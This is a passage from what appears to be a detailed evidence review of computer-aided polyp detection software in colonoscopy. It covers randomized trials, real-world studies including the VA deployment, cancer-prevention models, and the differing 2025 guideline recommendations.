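|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2024 | Novices who had never done a colonoscopy independently | 20.7% | 16.2% |
| Japan, 2024 | Trainees with up to 20 colonoscopies | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Hong Kong, 2024 | Trainees with fewer than 500 | 57.5% | 44.5% |
| US, 2026 | Gastroenterology fellows | 40.4% | 34.9% |
| Italy and Switzerland, 2022 | Independent endoscopists with fewer than 2,000 | 53.3% | 44.5% |

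The US researchers randomized procedure rooms and working days, not individual patients. Leaving the independent endoscopists out hardly changes the pooled result (1.16).

Shinozaki and colleagues give a different figure for the Chinese trial. They count 48 of 229 patients (21.0%) in the group without CADe as having an adenoma detected, which would mean CADe brought no gain. The trial is small, so using their count would lower the pooled risk ratio only slightly, to about 1.15.

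The gain was larger in the right side of the colon (risk ratio 1.31), where endoscopists miss more. There was no gain in advanced adenomas (0.97), but the interval of 0.73 to 1.29 is wide enough to include a sizeable decrease or increase. In the Hong Kong trial, trainees using CADe also removed harmless polyps from many more patients (52.1% against 35.0% without it). These results don't show whether trainees who use CADe become better endoscopists, because the trials measured only what trainees found while using it.

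The evidence that CADe helps beginners more than experts is weak. In Taiwan, ADR rose by about 10 points among endoscopists with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies and by about 3 points among the others, but a difference of that size between two subgroups could easily be chance. In the EndoMind trial, the four endoscopists with the lowest ADRs gained 5.9 points and the others about 1, with very wide intervals. In the early GI Genius trials, by contrast, the Italian experts in the 2020 trial gained 14 points, more than the 9 points gained by the less-experienced endoscopists in the 2022 trial. Downes and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about experience.

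### Endoscopists who know they are using CADe

In almost every trial, the endoscopists knew which patients were in the CADe group. Downes and colleagues note that none of the trials in their review was blinded. Endoscopists may have exposed more of the lining with the software on, as Watkins and colleagues suspect, or searched less carefully with it off. Either would make CADe look better than it is. Lux and colleagues report that the 44-trial analysis rated the certainty of its evidence on ADR as "very low", partly because of the risk of bias.

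Longer inspection times may be a sign of this problem. Endoscopists spent about half a minute longer on inspection with CADe in the 21-trial analysis, 49 seconds longer in Taiwan and 57 seconds longer in Italy. They may have spent the extra time checking alerts, or they may have looked more thoroughly. When Shinozaki and colleagues kept only the trials that reported no significant difference in withdrawal time, eight of 13 products still appeared to raise ADR, so longer inspection probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

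Two studies tried to address the lack of blinding, and their results support different conclusions. In a 2020 Chinese trial of EndoScreener, described in its title as double-blind, the ADR was 34.1% with CADe and 28.0% without it. The 6-point gain is similar to that in the unblinded trials, but it comes from a single center.

In the other study, by Sinonquel and colleagues, the endoscopist worked without seeing the software's output while a second observer watched it. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the software's extra findings raised ADR by only 1.1 points. Most of these findings were adenomas under 5 mm, and the extra findings changed the date of the next colonoscopy for 2.3% of patients. This design measures only what the software adds to an unaided search, so it leaves out any benefit from endoscopists searching differently when CADe is on. It could also understate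 the benefit if the endoscopists were unusually careful because someone was checking their work.

If the 1.1 points are typical, most of the gain in the unblinded trials comes from how endoscopists behave when they know the software is on. A large trial at several centers could test this by showing real alerts to one group and sham alerts to the other.

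## Does the benefit appear in routine practice?

Studies of routine practice have had mixed results. Endoscopists at several clinics found no more adenomas after they got CADe, and those at one Israeli hospital found fewer. But the largest and best-designed study, published in June 2026, found that ADR rose by about 5 percentage points at US veterans' hospitals that received the device, relative to hospitals that did not. Much of the variation seems to come from studies that were too small or lacked a comparison group without CADe.

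### The Stanford trial

*Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a clinic simply installs the software. Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit had five GI Genius devices from February to May 2022. The endoscopists received the standard startup training, and signs on the monitors reminded them to consider switching the device on. The researchers didn't tell them what they expected to find or otherwise try to influence how they worked.

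The analysis compares 619 screening and surveillance colonoscopies by 24 endoscopists with the same number that each had done shortly before. The endoscopists used the device in 97% of colonoscopies. Five other units in the same health system had no devices and served as controls.

| Measure | Device site, before | Device site, during | Control sites, before | Control sites, during | Estimated effect of CADe (95% confidence interval) |
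|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 41.8% | 40.1% | 40.7% | 35.8% | Odds ratio 1.14 (0.83–1.56) |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma | 8.1% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 8.1% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.51–1.17) |
| Patients with an SSL | 9.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 8.0% | Odds ratio 1.05 (0.64–1.73) |
| APC | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.71 | Ratio 1.08 (0.80–1.45) |
| Withdrawal time | 17.5 min | 18.0 min | 13.2 min | 12.8 min | Ratio 1.07 (0.95–1.20) |

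None of these effects is statistically significant, but the paper's title is more definite than its data. ADR fell by 1.7 points at the device site and by 4.9 points at the control sites, a difference of 3.2 points in favor of CADe. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −5 to 11 points, which includes both a moderate loss and the 8-point average gain from the randomized trials.

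The third of endoscopists with the lowest ADRs didn't visibly benefit. Their ADR was 28.5% before the device and 27.5% with it. ADR rose from 40.5% to 43.2% in the middle third and fell from 53.5% to 47.7% in the top third. These figures come only from the site that used the device, so they don't account for whatever lowered ADR at the other units.

When endoscopists removed no polyps, their average withdrawal time rose from 13.4 to 16.3 minutes at the device site and fell slightly elsewhere (P = 0.052). They may have spent the extra time checking false alerts. The result could also be due to chance, because it was one of many comparisons.

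Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may have canceled out a real benefit by dismissing correct alerts, exposing less of the lining, or dismissing suspicious spots because the software didn't mark them. The researchers recommend that clinics introduce CADe more deliberately, for example by discussing with endoscopists what the software can achieve, but they didn't test whether that helps.

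### Before-and-after studies

Most other studies of routine practice compare a clinic's results before and after it adopted CADe. *Artificial Intelligence-Aided Colonoscopy Does Not Increase Adenoma Detection Rate* (Levy, Bruckmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which installed GI Genius in all its endoscopy suites. ADR fell from 35.2% in the six months before installation to 30.3% in the six months after.

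*Artificial intelligence-aided colonoscopy does not increase cancer detection* (Gotkine, 2022) reports a comparison of 2,175 earlier colonoscopies with 1,969 later ones by 30 gastroenterologists. Despite the headline, the study was about adenomas and other polyps. The median procedure time fell by two minutes to 22 minutes. Removing fewer polyps would save some time, but procedures in which the endoscopist found no polyps also got shorter, by a minute. The endoscopists may have searched less carefully because they trusted the software, or they may have been busier.

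The fall of 4.9 points is too large to attribute to chance alone, but without a control group, nobody can tell whether the device caused it. At Stanford, ADR also fell by 4.9 points in units without a device. Those units were small enough for chance to explain the fall, but it shows how easily researchers could mistake an unrelated change for an effect of CADe in a before-and-after study.

Favorable results have the same weakness. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* (2025) followed a family doctor and two general surgeons at a rural US medical center. Their combined ADR rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after they got CADe. Most of the increase came from one surgeon, whose rate rose from 31.2% to 40.1%, while the other surgeon's rose only from 28.3% to 30.4%.

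A change in who does the colonoscopies can also look like an effect of the software. In *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026) studied seven endoscopists at a Melbourne hospital that introduced ENDO-AID in July 2023. They grouped the endoscopists by how often nurses remembered them using it.

| Use of CADe | Endoscopists | Colonoscopies before | ADR before | Colonoscopies after | ADR after |
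|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 226 | 64.2% | 267 | 58.1% |
| In 50% to 99% of procedures | 4 | 393 | 29.0% | 105 | 41.9% |
| Never | 1 | 17 | 23.6% | 14 | 14.3% |

With all groups combined, ADR rose from 41% to 52%. But the two endoscopists with the highest ADR did 36% of the colonoscopies before and 69% afterward. If each group had kept its original share, the later ADR would have been about 47%, so roughly half of the 11-point rise comes from the change in who did the colonoscopies. Rao and colleagues accounted for this shift by analyzing the groups separately and by adjusting for the endoscopist in their overall model, which gave an odds ratio of 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.01).

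Even the gain among the four frequent users is doubtful. They did far fewer colonoscopies in the second period, and their patients may have differed from those in the first. When the researchers excluded diagnostic colonoscopies, this group's adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose only from 47.0% to 50.0%, which could easily be due to chance.

Rao and colleagues also report that the two constant users more than doubled the adenomas they found per patient, from 0.90 to 2.08, even though the share of patients in whom they found any fell from 64.2% to 58.1%. Among patients with at least one adenoma found, the average would have risen from 1.4 (0.90/0.642) to 3.6 (2.08/0.581). No randomized trial described above found an effect nearly that large, so a change in patients or record-keeping is a more likely explanation.

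### Pooling the nonrandomized studies

Two teams published pooled analyses of studies like these in 2024. In *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, Patel, Hassan and colleagues combined eight nonrandomized studies with 9,782 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 44% with computer-aided detection and 38% without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (risk ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.28). Adenomas per colonoscopy, harmless lesions per colonoscopy and withdrawal time didn't differ significantly either.

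Patel and colleagues conclude that CADe doesn't improve detection in routine practice, but their interval doesn't support such a firm conclusion. It includes the risk ratio of 1.21 that *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports for the 44 randomized trials. Patel and colleagues also rated the certainty of their evidence as very low.

The variation between studies gives Patel and colleagues a stronger argument. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* reports that ADR was higher *without* CADe in a third of the studies, whereas no trial in an earlier pooled analysis of randomized trials had such a result. They argue that this calls into question whether CADe has any benefit, not only how large it is. But we would also expect results in both directions from small studies whose comparison groups differ in ways unrelated to the software.

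Wei, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*, pooled 12 studies with 11,660 patients and found a risk ratio of 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.28). This estimate is nearly the same, but it is barely statistically significant. It was no longer significant when they left out two studies published only as abstracts.

Wei and colleagues call the improvement "clinically minimal" because ADR was 36.3% with CADe and 35.8% without it. Those percentages are misleading because they add up all the patients, and the Israeli study supplies more than a third of them. Excluding that study, the totals in the paper's table give an ADR of about 39.7% with CADe and 36.1% without it. The risk ratio of 1.13 comes from a method that gives the largest study less weight. That ratio would mean a gain of almost 5 percentage points from a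 starting ADR of 35.8%.

Ten of the 12 studies compared CADe only with an earlier period. The table also compares Stanford's 40.1% with the device to only the 41.8% before it, omitting the fall at the control sites. As a result, a study that slightly favored CADe appears to favor standard colonoscopy.

### The study in veterans' hospitals

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, was able to do a much better comparison because it could not afford enough devices for all its medical centers. In late 2022 it bought more than 100 GI Genius devices and gave them to centers chosen at random, according to MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*.

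Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 facilities that received devices between October 2022 and February 2023 with 97 that did not. They assigned each control facility a random "deployment date" to define its before and after periods, and excluded facilities that had acquired CADe in some other way. The study covers 816 endoscopists and about 334,000 colonoscopies, more than 25 times as many as either pooled analysis.

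| | Colonoscopies before | ADR before | Colonoscopies after | ADR after | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with CADe | 71,594 | 50.7% | 35,399 | 54.9% | +4.2 points (3.48 to 4.74) |
| 97 control facilities | 151,792 | 51.8% | 75,415 | 51.1% | −0.7 points (−1.16 to −0.28) |

The effect of the device is the difference between the two changes, 4.2 − (−0.7) = 4.9 points, or about one more patient with an adenoma found for every 20 colonoscopies. The calculation assumes that without the device, ADR at the first group of facilities would also have fallen by 0.7 points. Random assignment makes this assumption plausible, but it is less plausible at Stanford, where the researchers compared the largest unit with smaller ones.

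The odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28) after adjustment for differences between patients, endoscopists and facilities. The unadjusted percentages give almost exactly the same figure, so these differences seem to have mattered little. An odds ratio of 1.22 here means that endoscopists found adenomas in roughly 10% more patients, not 22% more. An ADR of 50.7% corresponds to odds of 1.03 (0.507/0.493), and multiplying by 1.22 gives 1.25, which corresponds to an ADR of about 55.6%. The 10% increase is close to the 11% and 13% in the two pooled analyses, but has far less uncertainty.

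The VA may have given priority in the assignment to facilities with a low ADR, according to a summary of a 2025 talk by Dominitz. If so, some of the later rise could be regression to the mean, but not much, because the two groups started only 1.1 points apart. Comparing the groups only in the later period gives a difference of 3.8 points (54.9 − 51.1), which is probably a fair lower estimate.

Among endoscopists who started with an ADR below 40%, 55% reached at least 40% after their facility received CADe, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. But 20% of those at control facilities also reached that level, so the full 55% can't be attributed to CADe.

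ADR also rose among endoscopists whose rate was already high, even above 65%, and the effect didn't vary with their specialty, sex or years of experience. The effect was slightly larger in older patients. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the odds ratio increased by a factor of 1.02 for every five years of patient age, which makes it about 8% higher at 75 than at 55 (1.02<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.08).

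The benefit was limited to adenomas. After adjustment, endoscopists with CADe didn't find more SSLs or significantly more cancers. The SSL result is less favorable than in the randomized trials, where Shinozaki and colleagues estimated that endoscopists using GI Genius found an SSL in a 25% larger share of patients. Stanford's estimate for SSLs was also close to no effect, though much less precise.

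Withdrawal times didn't change significantly in the roughly 13,000 colonoscopies for which the VA had recorded them. This suggests that the endoscopists didn't find more adenomas merely by looking for longer.

### What the veterans' endoscopists thought

The VA also surveyed 124 of the 269 endoscopists in the device group. About 78% liked using the device, and about three quarters used it in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. Half thought it raised too many false alerts, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Because fewer than half of the group responded, those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

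The researchers used the removal of harmless tissue as a stand-in for false alerts, and these removals didn't increase. This doesn't contradict the complaints, because a box around a fold may annoy an endoscopist who glances at it and removes nothing.

Forty percent of the respondents thought CADe had not changed their ADR, 46% thought CADe had raised it slightly, and 2.4% markedly. The Stanford endoscopists were similarly divided, although that trial found no significant gain. An endoscopist's impression is evidently a poor guide to whether CADe helps. A gain of one patient in 20 is hard to notice without keeping count, especially because nobody knows which adenomas the endoscopist would have found without CADe.

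### What the veterans' study leaves open

Dominitz and colleagues had no record of whether an endoscopist used CADe in a particular colonoscopy, so they measured the effect of having it available. The effect of using it is probably somewhat larger. If endoscopists switched it on in 80% of colonoscopies (a guess based on the survey) and it made no difference in the rest, the gain when it was on would be about 6 points (4.9/0.8).

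Comparing whole facilities, rather than individual colonoscopies with and without computer-aided detection, avoids confusing the effect of the software with the reasons for using it. Endoscopists may switch the device on mainly for difficult examinations or for patients in whom they expect to find something.

The researchers also had no data on polyp size, advanced adenomas or why patients had a colonoscopy. They therefore can't show whether the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, as in the randomized trials, though that seems likely.

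Finally, most of the patients were men. The effect was similar in women, but it may differ in clinics whose patients have fewer adenomas than veterans do. (The VA funded the study. One of the authors has been a consultant for Olympus, which makes a competing product.)

### Why do the results conflict?

Patel et al. and Wei et al. suggest that the gain may be larger in randomized trials than in routine practice because endoscopists in trials know that researchers are watching their results.

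This explanation has little to account for in the veterans' study. The gain there was 4.9 points, close to the 5.6 points in multicenter randomized trials, and the difference is even smaller after allowing for colonoscopies in which the device was off. VA endoscopists may also have felt watched, because the VA tracks each endoscopist's ADR on an internal dashboard, but it did so with and without CADe. Enthusiasm for a new device could still have contributed to the gain.

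Another popular explanation is a high starting ADR. It is the most natural explanation for results like those in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, where endoscopists found adenomas in more than half of patients with or without CADe. Rao and colleagues use it to explain the results of their two constant users and of an earlier Australian study, in which ADR was 52.1% with CADe and 52.6% without it.

The veterans' study is strong evidence against a general rule that endoscopists with lower adenoma detection rates (ADRs) benefit more. The average endoscopist there started with an ADR of about 50%, and ADR rose to a similar extent at every starting level. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that this surprised him, because he had expected those with low ADRs to benefit more. The lack of a visible gain among Stanford's weakest endoscopists is further evidence against the rule. ADR must have some ceiling,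 since some patients have no adenomas, but most endoscopists seem to be well below it.

Selective use doesn't fit the pattern either. CADe can't help when it is off, and Patel and colleagues mention underuse as a possible reason for their result. Wei and colleagues cite a later abstract in which GI Genius mainly helped endoscopists who used it in most of their cases. But Stanford's endoscopists used CADe almost always and had no significant gain, while those in the VA apparently used it less often and had a significant gain. In Melbourne, ADR rose among endoscopists who used CADe in some procedures but not among those who used it in all.

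Differences between products could matter more, because Wei and colleagues found no benefit in the four published studies of GI Genius (risk ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.07). However, the Israeli study dominates that pooled result, and the data omit Stanford's control sites. The VA also used GI Genius, and Shinozaki and colleagues found that it raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 15% in randomized trials.

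The VA installed its devices at least five months after the Stanford trial ended, so they may have run newer software than Stanford's. In the German comparison, an updated version was faster than the original. But an early version produced a 14-point gain in the 2020 Italian trial, so old software can't fully explain Stanford's result of zero.

Results for other products are no more consistent. In a 2021 Japanese study of routine practice, ADR was 26.4% with EndoBRAIN-EYE and 19.9% without it. The randomized trial of EndoBRAIN-EYE listed among the null results above found 50.7% with it and 54.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Unusually, the result was better in routine practice than in the trial.

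Small samples explain more of the disagreement between the two studies. A study designed like Stanford's would need about 3,000 colonoscopies in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. Stanford's groups had between 538 and 619, which gave the study less than a one-in-four chance. Although the two studies reached opposite conclusions, their estimates differ little. Stanford's odds ratio of 1.14 is only slightly below the VA's 1.22, which is well within Stanford's confidence interval.

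The Israeli result is harder to reconcile with the others. The study included more than 4,000 colonoscopies, so the fall of 4.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Either CADe made the endoscopists less careful, which would fit the shorter procedures, or something else changed at the hospital that year.

Changes over time are a problem for every study without a control group, even a large one. In an extreme example presented at a 2026 conference, researchers compared more than 1.5 million US patients from 2015 to 2019 with as many from 2022 to 2025, which they called the AI adoption era, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. ADR was higher in the later period, and the rate of cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy was about half as high, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy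 linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026).

The study compared two periods, not colonoscopies with and without CADe. Many endoscopists in the later period presumably didn't have the software, and any other improvement between the periods would count as a benefit of AI. Matching patients by age, sex and other characteristics can't correct for that.

A separate VA program to improve colonoscopy quality had enrolled 73 sites and 528 providers by March 2023, just as the devices were arriving, according to the University of California, San Francisco. Because the VA assigned the devices at random, that program should have affected both groups of facilities about equally.

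Future studies in the VA will have hardly any facilities without CADe to use as controls. Partly because of these results, the VA decided to buy CADe for all its facilities, and it has since distributed 385 devices to 153 of them. It now records whether endoscopists use the device in each colonoscopy, which fills one of the study's main gaps.

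## Do the additional findings prevent cancer, and what do guidelines advise?

Nobody knows yet whether CADe prevents cancer. No randomized trial has shown fewer cancers or cancer deaths, so the panels that wrote the 2025 guidelines relied on a computer model. It estimates that over ten years CADe would prevent 11 cancers per 10,000 people screened and put 635 more people under surveillance, but the range of uncertainty includes an increase in cancers. Three panels worked from largely the same evidence. One made a weak recommendation against routine use, one made a weak recommendation for it, and one made no recommendation.

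### Adenoma detection as a stand-in for cancer

A missed polyp may take years to become a cancer, but a hospital can calculate an endoscopist's ADR within weeks. Trials therefore use ADR as a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A surrogate is reliable only if a treatment that changes it also changes the outcome. The evidence for ADR as a surrogate comes from endoscopists who worked without AI.

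NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) reports that clinical experts doubted the link applies to software. They thought endoscopists in the older studies had probably raised their ADRs through better technique. Better technique brings more of the lining into view, including larger lesions behind folds, and CADe can't do that.

The extra adenomas are also mostly small. One of NICE's experts said that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer. In the pooled trials, endoscopists using CADe found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, or 2,200 more per 10,000 patients (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*). If all of them were under 5 mm, removing them would prevent about two cancers at most.

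Any larger benefit has to come from finding more advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous. The same trials found 0.13 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.12 without it, or about 100 more per 10,000 patients. To prevent the 11 cancers in the model's estimate, about one in nine of these extra adenomas would have to be one that would become cancer within ten years if not removed. That seems possible for advanced adenomas. But CADe may not find any more of them, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.01 fewer per colonoscopy to 0.02 more.

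There are also good reasons to expect some benefit. Overlooked lesions are a major cause of post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer (cancer diagnosed after a colonoscopy that did not find it), according to the World Endoscopy Organization's 2023 position statement, *Benefits and challenges in implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In the pooled trials, the share of patients with an advanced lesion rose from 11.5% without CADe to 12.7% with it. Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, told GI & Hepatology News that research showing that CADe finds more advanced polyps partly answers the criticism that it mostly finds harmless ones.

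Finding a small adenoma can also help indirectly, because the patient may return sooner for another colonoscopy, which gives the endoscopist another chance to find something more serious. Some of the protection that patients get from endoscopists with high ADRs may come from these earlier repeat examinations, and CADe would provide that part of the protection too.

The Polish results described earlier suggest otherwise, though they are imprecise. They showed no visible benefit from raising an ADR that was already at least 26%, and the average ADR without the software in the CADe trials was 36.7%.

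So CADe probably prevents some cancers, but each point of ADR gained through CADe probably prevents fewer than a point gained through better technique. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, also warns against inferring cancer prevention directly from ADR. If technique explains most of the link between ADR and cancer prevention, software that monitors technique could prevent more cancers than CADe does. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Endoscopic Adenoma and Cancer Detection* (2026) recommends combining CADe with programs that track withdrawal speed and how much of the lining has come into view.

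### The model behind the guidelines

*Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) describes a microsimulation commissioned by the BMJ, a medical journal, and MAGIC, a foundation that develops guidelines. A microsimulation follows many imaginary people individually and decides at random what happens to each, using probabilities from real studies. This one simulated four groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69. Two groups had colonoscopy as their first screening test, one with CADe and one without. The other two had colonoscopy after a positive stool test (FIT), again one with CADe and one without.

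Bretthauer and colleagues describe the main inputs:

- A multinational randomized trial supplied the effect of colonoscopy screening on cancer, and Nordic cancer data supplied survival.
- An Italian registry supplied the data on people with a positive FIT, and the modelers checked the results against the Dutch screening program.
- The modelers sorted endoscopists into ADR categories and took the link between ADR and later cancer from the Polish study.
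- Everyone attended every screening and surveillance appointment.
- The simulation stopped after ten years.

The link between ADR and cancer is the model's weak point. The model assumes that a one-point increase in ADR from software has the same effect on cancer as a one-point difference in ADR between Polish physicians. It can therefore estimate how much cancer CADe would prevent if this assumption held, but it can't test whether CADe prevents cancer.

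These are the results for people whose first screening test is a colonoscopy, per 10,000 over ten years:

| Outcome | Without CADe | With CADe | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Death from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| Post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer | 34 | 23 | 11 fewer (22 fewer to 12 more) |
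| Follow-up colonoscopy needed | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |
| Perforation | 1 | 1 | No difference |

(The text of the paper swaps the two figures for deaths. The table there has them in this order, which matches the stated fall of two.)

About 900 people would need a colonoscopy with CADe to prevent one cancer. About 58 more people would come under surveillance for each cancer prevented (635/11), and about 320 more for each death prevented.

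All 11 prevented cancers are post-colonoscopy cancers. The other cancers, presumably those found at the colonoscopy, number 48 per 10,000 with or without CADe. In the model, CADe therefore prevents almost a third of post-colonoscopy cancers (11/34), which looks like an overestimate. Corley and colleagues found a 3% lower risk for each additional percentage point of ADR. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would correspond to a risk about 22% lower (0.97<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.78), or 7 fewer cancers per 10,000.

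The assumed 8-point gain is high compared with the gains of 4.9 points in the veterans' hospitals and 5.6 in the multicenter trials. Hassan, Repici and colleagues report that their results are sensitive to this assumption. If benefit and burden both shrink in proportion to the gain, a 5-point gain would mean about 7 fewer cancers and 400 more people under surveillance, the same ratio as with an 8-point gain.

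Among people with a positive FIT, cancers fall from 582 to 577 per 10,000, a difference of 5 (33 fewer to 15 more), and the number under surveillance rises by 82, from 5,226 to 5,308. That is about 16 more people under surveillance for each cancer prevented, compared with 58. More than half of these patients need surveillance anyway, so finding an extra adenoma is less likely to change their follow-up. The reduction in cancers is also smaller, and just as uncertain. Still, the surveillance figure that the guideline panels quote applies better to countries such as the US and Germany than to England, where screening colonoscopies follow a positive FIT.

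### Models that run for a lifetime

A ten-year limit biases the model against CADe. If an adenoma would have taken 15 years to become a cancer, the model counts the repeat colonoscopies that follow its removal but not the cancer that removal prevented.

Projected benefits are much larger in models that follow people until death. In a 2023 American model by Thiruvengadam and colleagues, with screening from age 45 to 75, CADe prevents 79 cancers and 34 deaths per 10,000 people and saves $143 per person, according to the review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*. CADe would remain cost-effective at up to $579 extra per colonoscopy, or if it raised ADR only from 26% to 30%. Most of the benefit comes from helping endoscopists with an ADR below 25%, since CADe still prevents 67 cancers when it helps only them.

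Areia, Mori and colleagues modeled the whole US population in *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*. They estimated that CADe would prevent 7,194 cancers and 2,089 deaths a year and save $290 million, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening*.

An older model, which used data from the same 136 Californian physicians whom Corley and colleagues studied, provides a rough check. In the model, patients' lifetime risk of cancer is 26.6 per 1,000 when their physicians are in the lowest fifth for ADR (average 15.3%) and 12.5 per 1,000 when they are in the highest (average 38.7%), according to The ASCO Post. That is about 6 fewer cancers per 10,000 people for each point of ADR, or 48 for 8 points. The lifetime benefit could therefore be several times the ten-year figure of 11. But all these estimates depend on the same untested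 link between software-assisted ADR and cancer.

### Overdiagnosis and repeat colonoscopies

Overdiagnosis means finding a lesion that would never have harmed the patient. Detecting more adenomas increases both overdiagnosis and cancer prevention, and doctors can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed and which were spared cancer. Healio (2025) reports that the AGA panel warned of considerable uncertainty about how many of the extra polyps would have become cancer.

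In the model, endoscopists using CADe find an adenoma in roughly 800 more people per 10,000, and about 11 people avoid cancer within ten years, or one for every 73 additional people found to have an adenoma. Some of the others may benefit later. Most will have had a harmless growth removed, and many will be told to come back for another colonoscopy. Benjamin Lebwohl, who co-wrote the AGA guideline, is confident that AI will lead to "more polyps removed and more colonoscopies" but less sure how much cancer it will prevent, according to Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*.

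The number of repeat colonoscopies depends heavily on local rules. In the microsimulation, 635 more people need follow-up for every 800 more found to have an adenoma. Trials suggest a smaller effect, at least on intensive surveillance. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* cites a 2022 analysis of pooled trials by Mori and colleagues, in which the share of patients due for intensive surveillance under US guidelines rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, or 290 more per 10,000. Under the British rules described earlier, one extra tiny adenoma would rarely make a patient high-risk.

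Guideline writers could therefore reduce much of this burden without changing the software. The AGA wants them to reassess follow-up intervals as CADe reveals more polyps. If tiny adenomas rarely become cancer, calling fewer people back because of them would result in few missed cancers.

### Three panels, three positions

The BMJ panel, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) published their positions in spring 2025. All three used the microsimulation and a review of more than 40 randomized trials.

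| Panel | Position | Patients covered | What weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ | Weakly against routine use | Adults having a colonoscopy for any reason | Likely burdens, set against a small and uncertain benefit |
| ESGE | Weakly in favor (13 votes to 6) | Screening and polyp surveillance only | The chance of avoiding cancer or death |
| AGA | No recommendation | Adults having a colonoscopy | A close trade-off, including costs and resources |

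The ESGE ballot shows the disagreement most clearly, because members chose between two prepared statements. Both describe the benefit as uncertain and mention extra surveillance, anxiety and overdiagnosis. The statement against CADe says most well-informed patients would decline it because avoiding those burdens matters more than an uncertain benefit, while the statement in favor says most would want it because a chance of avoiding cancer matters more.

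Bretthauer and colleagues report that the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of what patients want from CADe, so both panels' claims about patients were guesses. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says the BMJ panel concluded from more general research that patients value lower mortality but worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and frequent surveillance. Researchers could ask people whether they would accept a 6% higher chance of needing another colonoscopy for a 0.1% lower chance of cancer over ten years. The answers would probably do more to settle this disagreement than another trial of adenoma detection.

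The make-up of the panels may also have mattered. The BMJ panel had three patient partners, 11 healthcare providers and seven methodologists. ESGE chose its 23 panelists from 94 members who applied, all with expertise in colonoscopy, and people who do colonoscopies for a living may worry less about doing more of them. (ESGE didn't let panelists with a financial interest in CADe vote.)

The AGA panel also considered costs and resources, which the BMJ panel left for a later version. *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the 8-point gain in ADR but rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer and deaths as very low.

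The positions are closer than they look. Shahnaz Sultan led the AGA guideline, which makes no recommendation, and is also an author of the BMJ guideline, which recommends weakly against computer-aided detection. A weak recommendation means that either choice is reasonable and that doctors should discuss it with the patient. The Hospitalist (2025) quotes Larry Kim, AGA's president-elect at the time, as saying, "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical."

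Groups that judged CADe mainly by the adenomas it finds were more favorable. *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* reports that 74.1% of voters at a December 2023 meeting gave the highest level of agreement to the statement that CADe improves adenoma detection. The World Endoscopy Organization's experts agreed unanimously that CADe probably makes colonoscopy more effective. Four out of five expected it to raise costs in the short term, and the same share thought later savings on cancer treatment could offset this.

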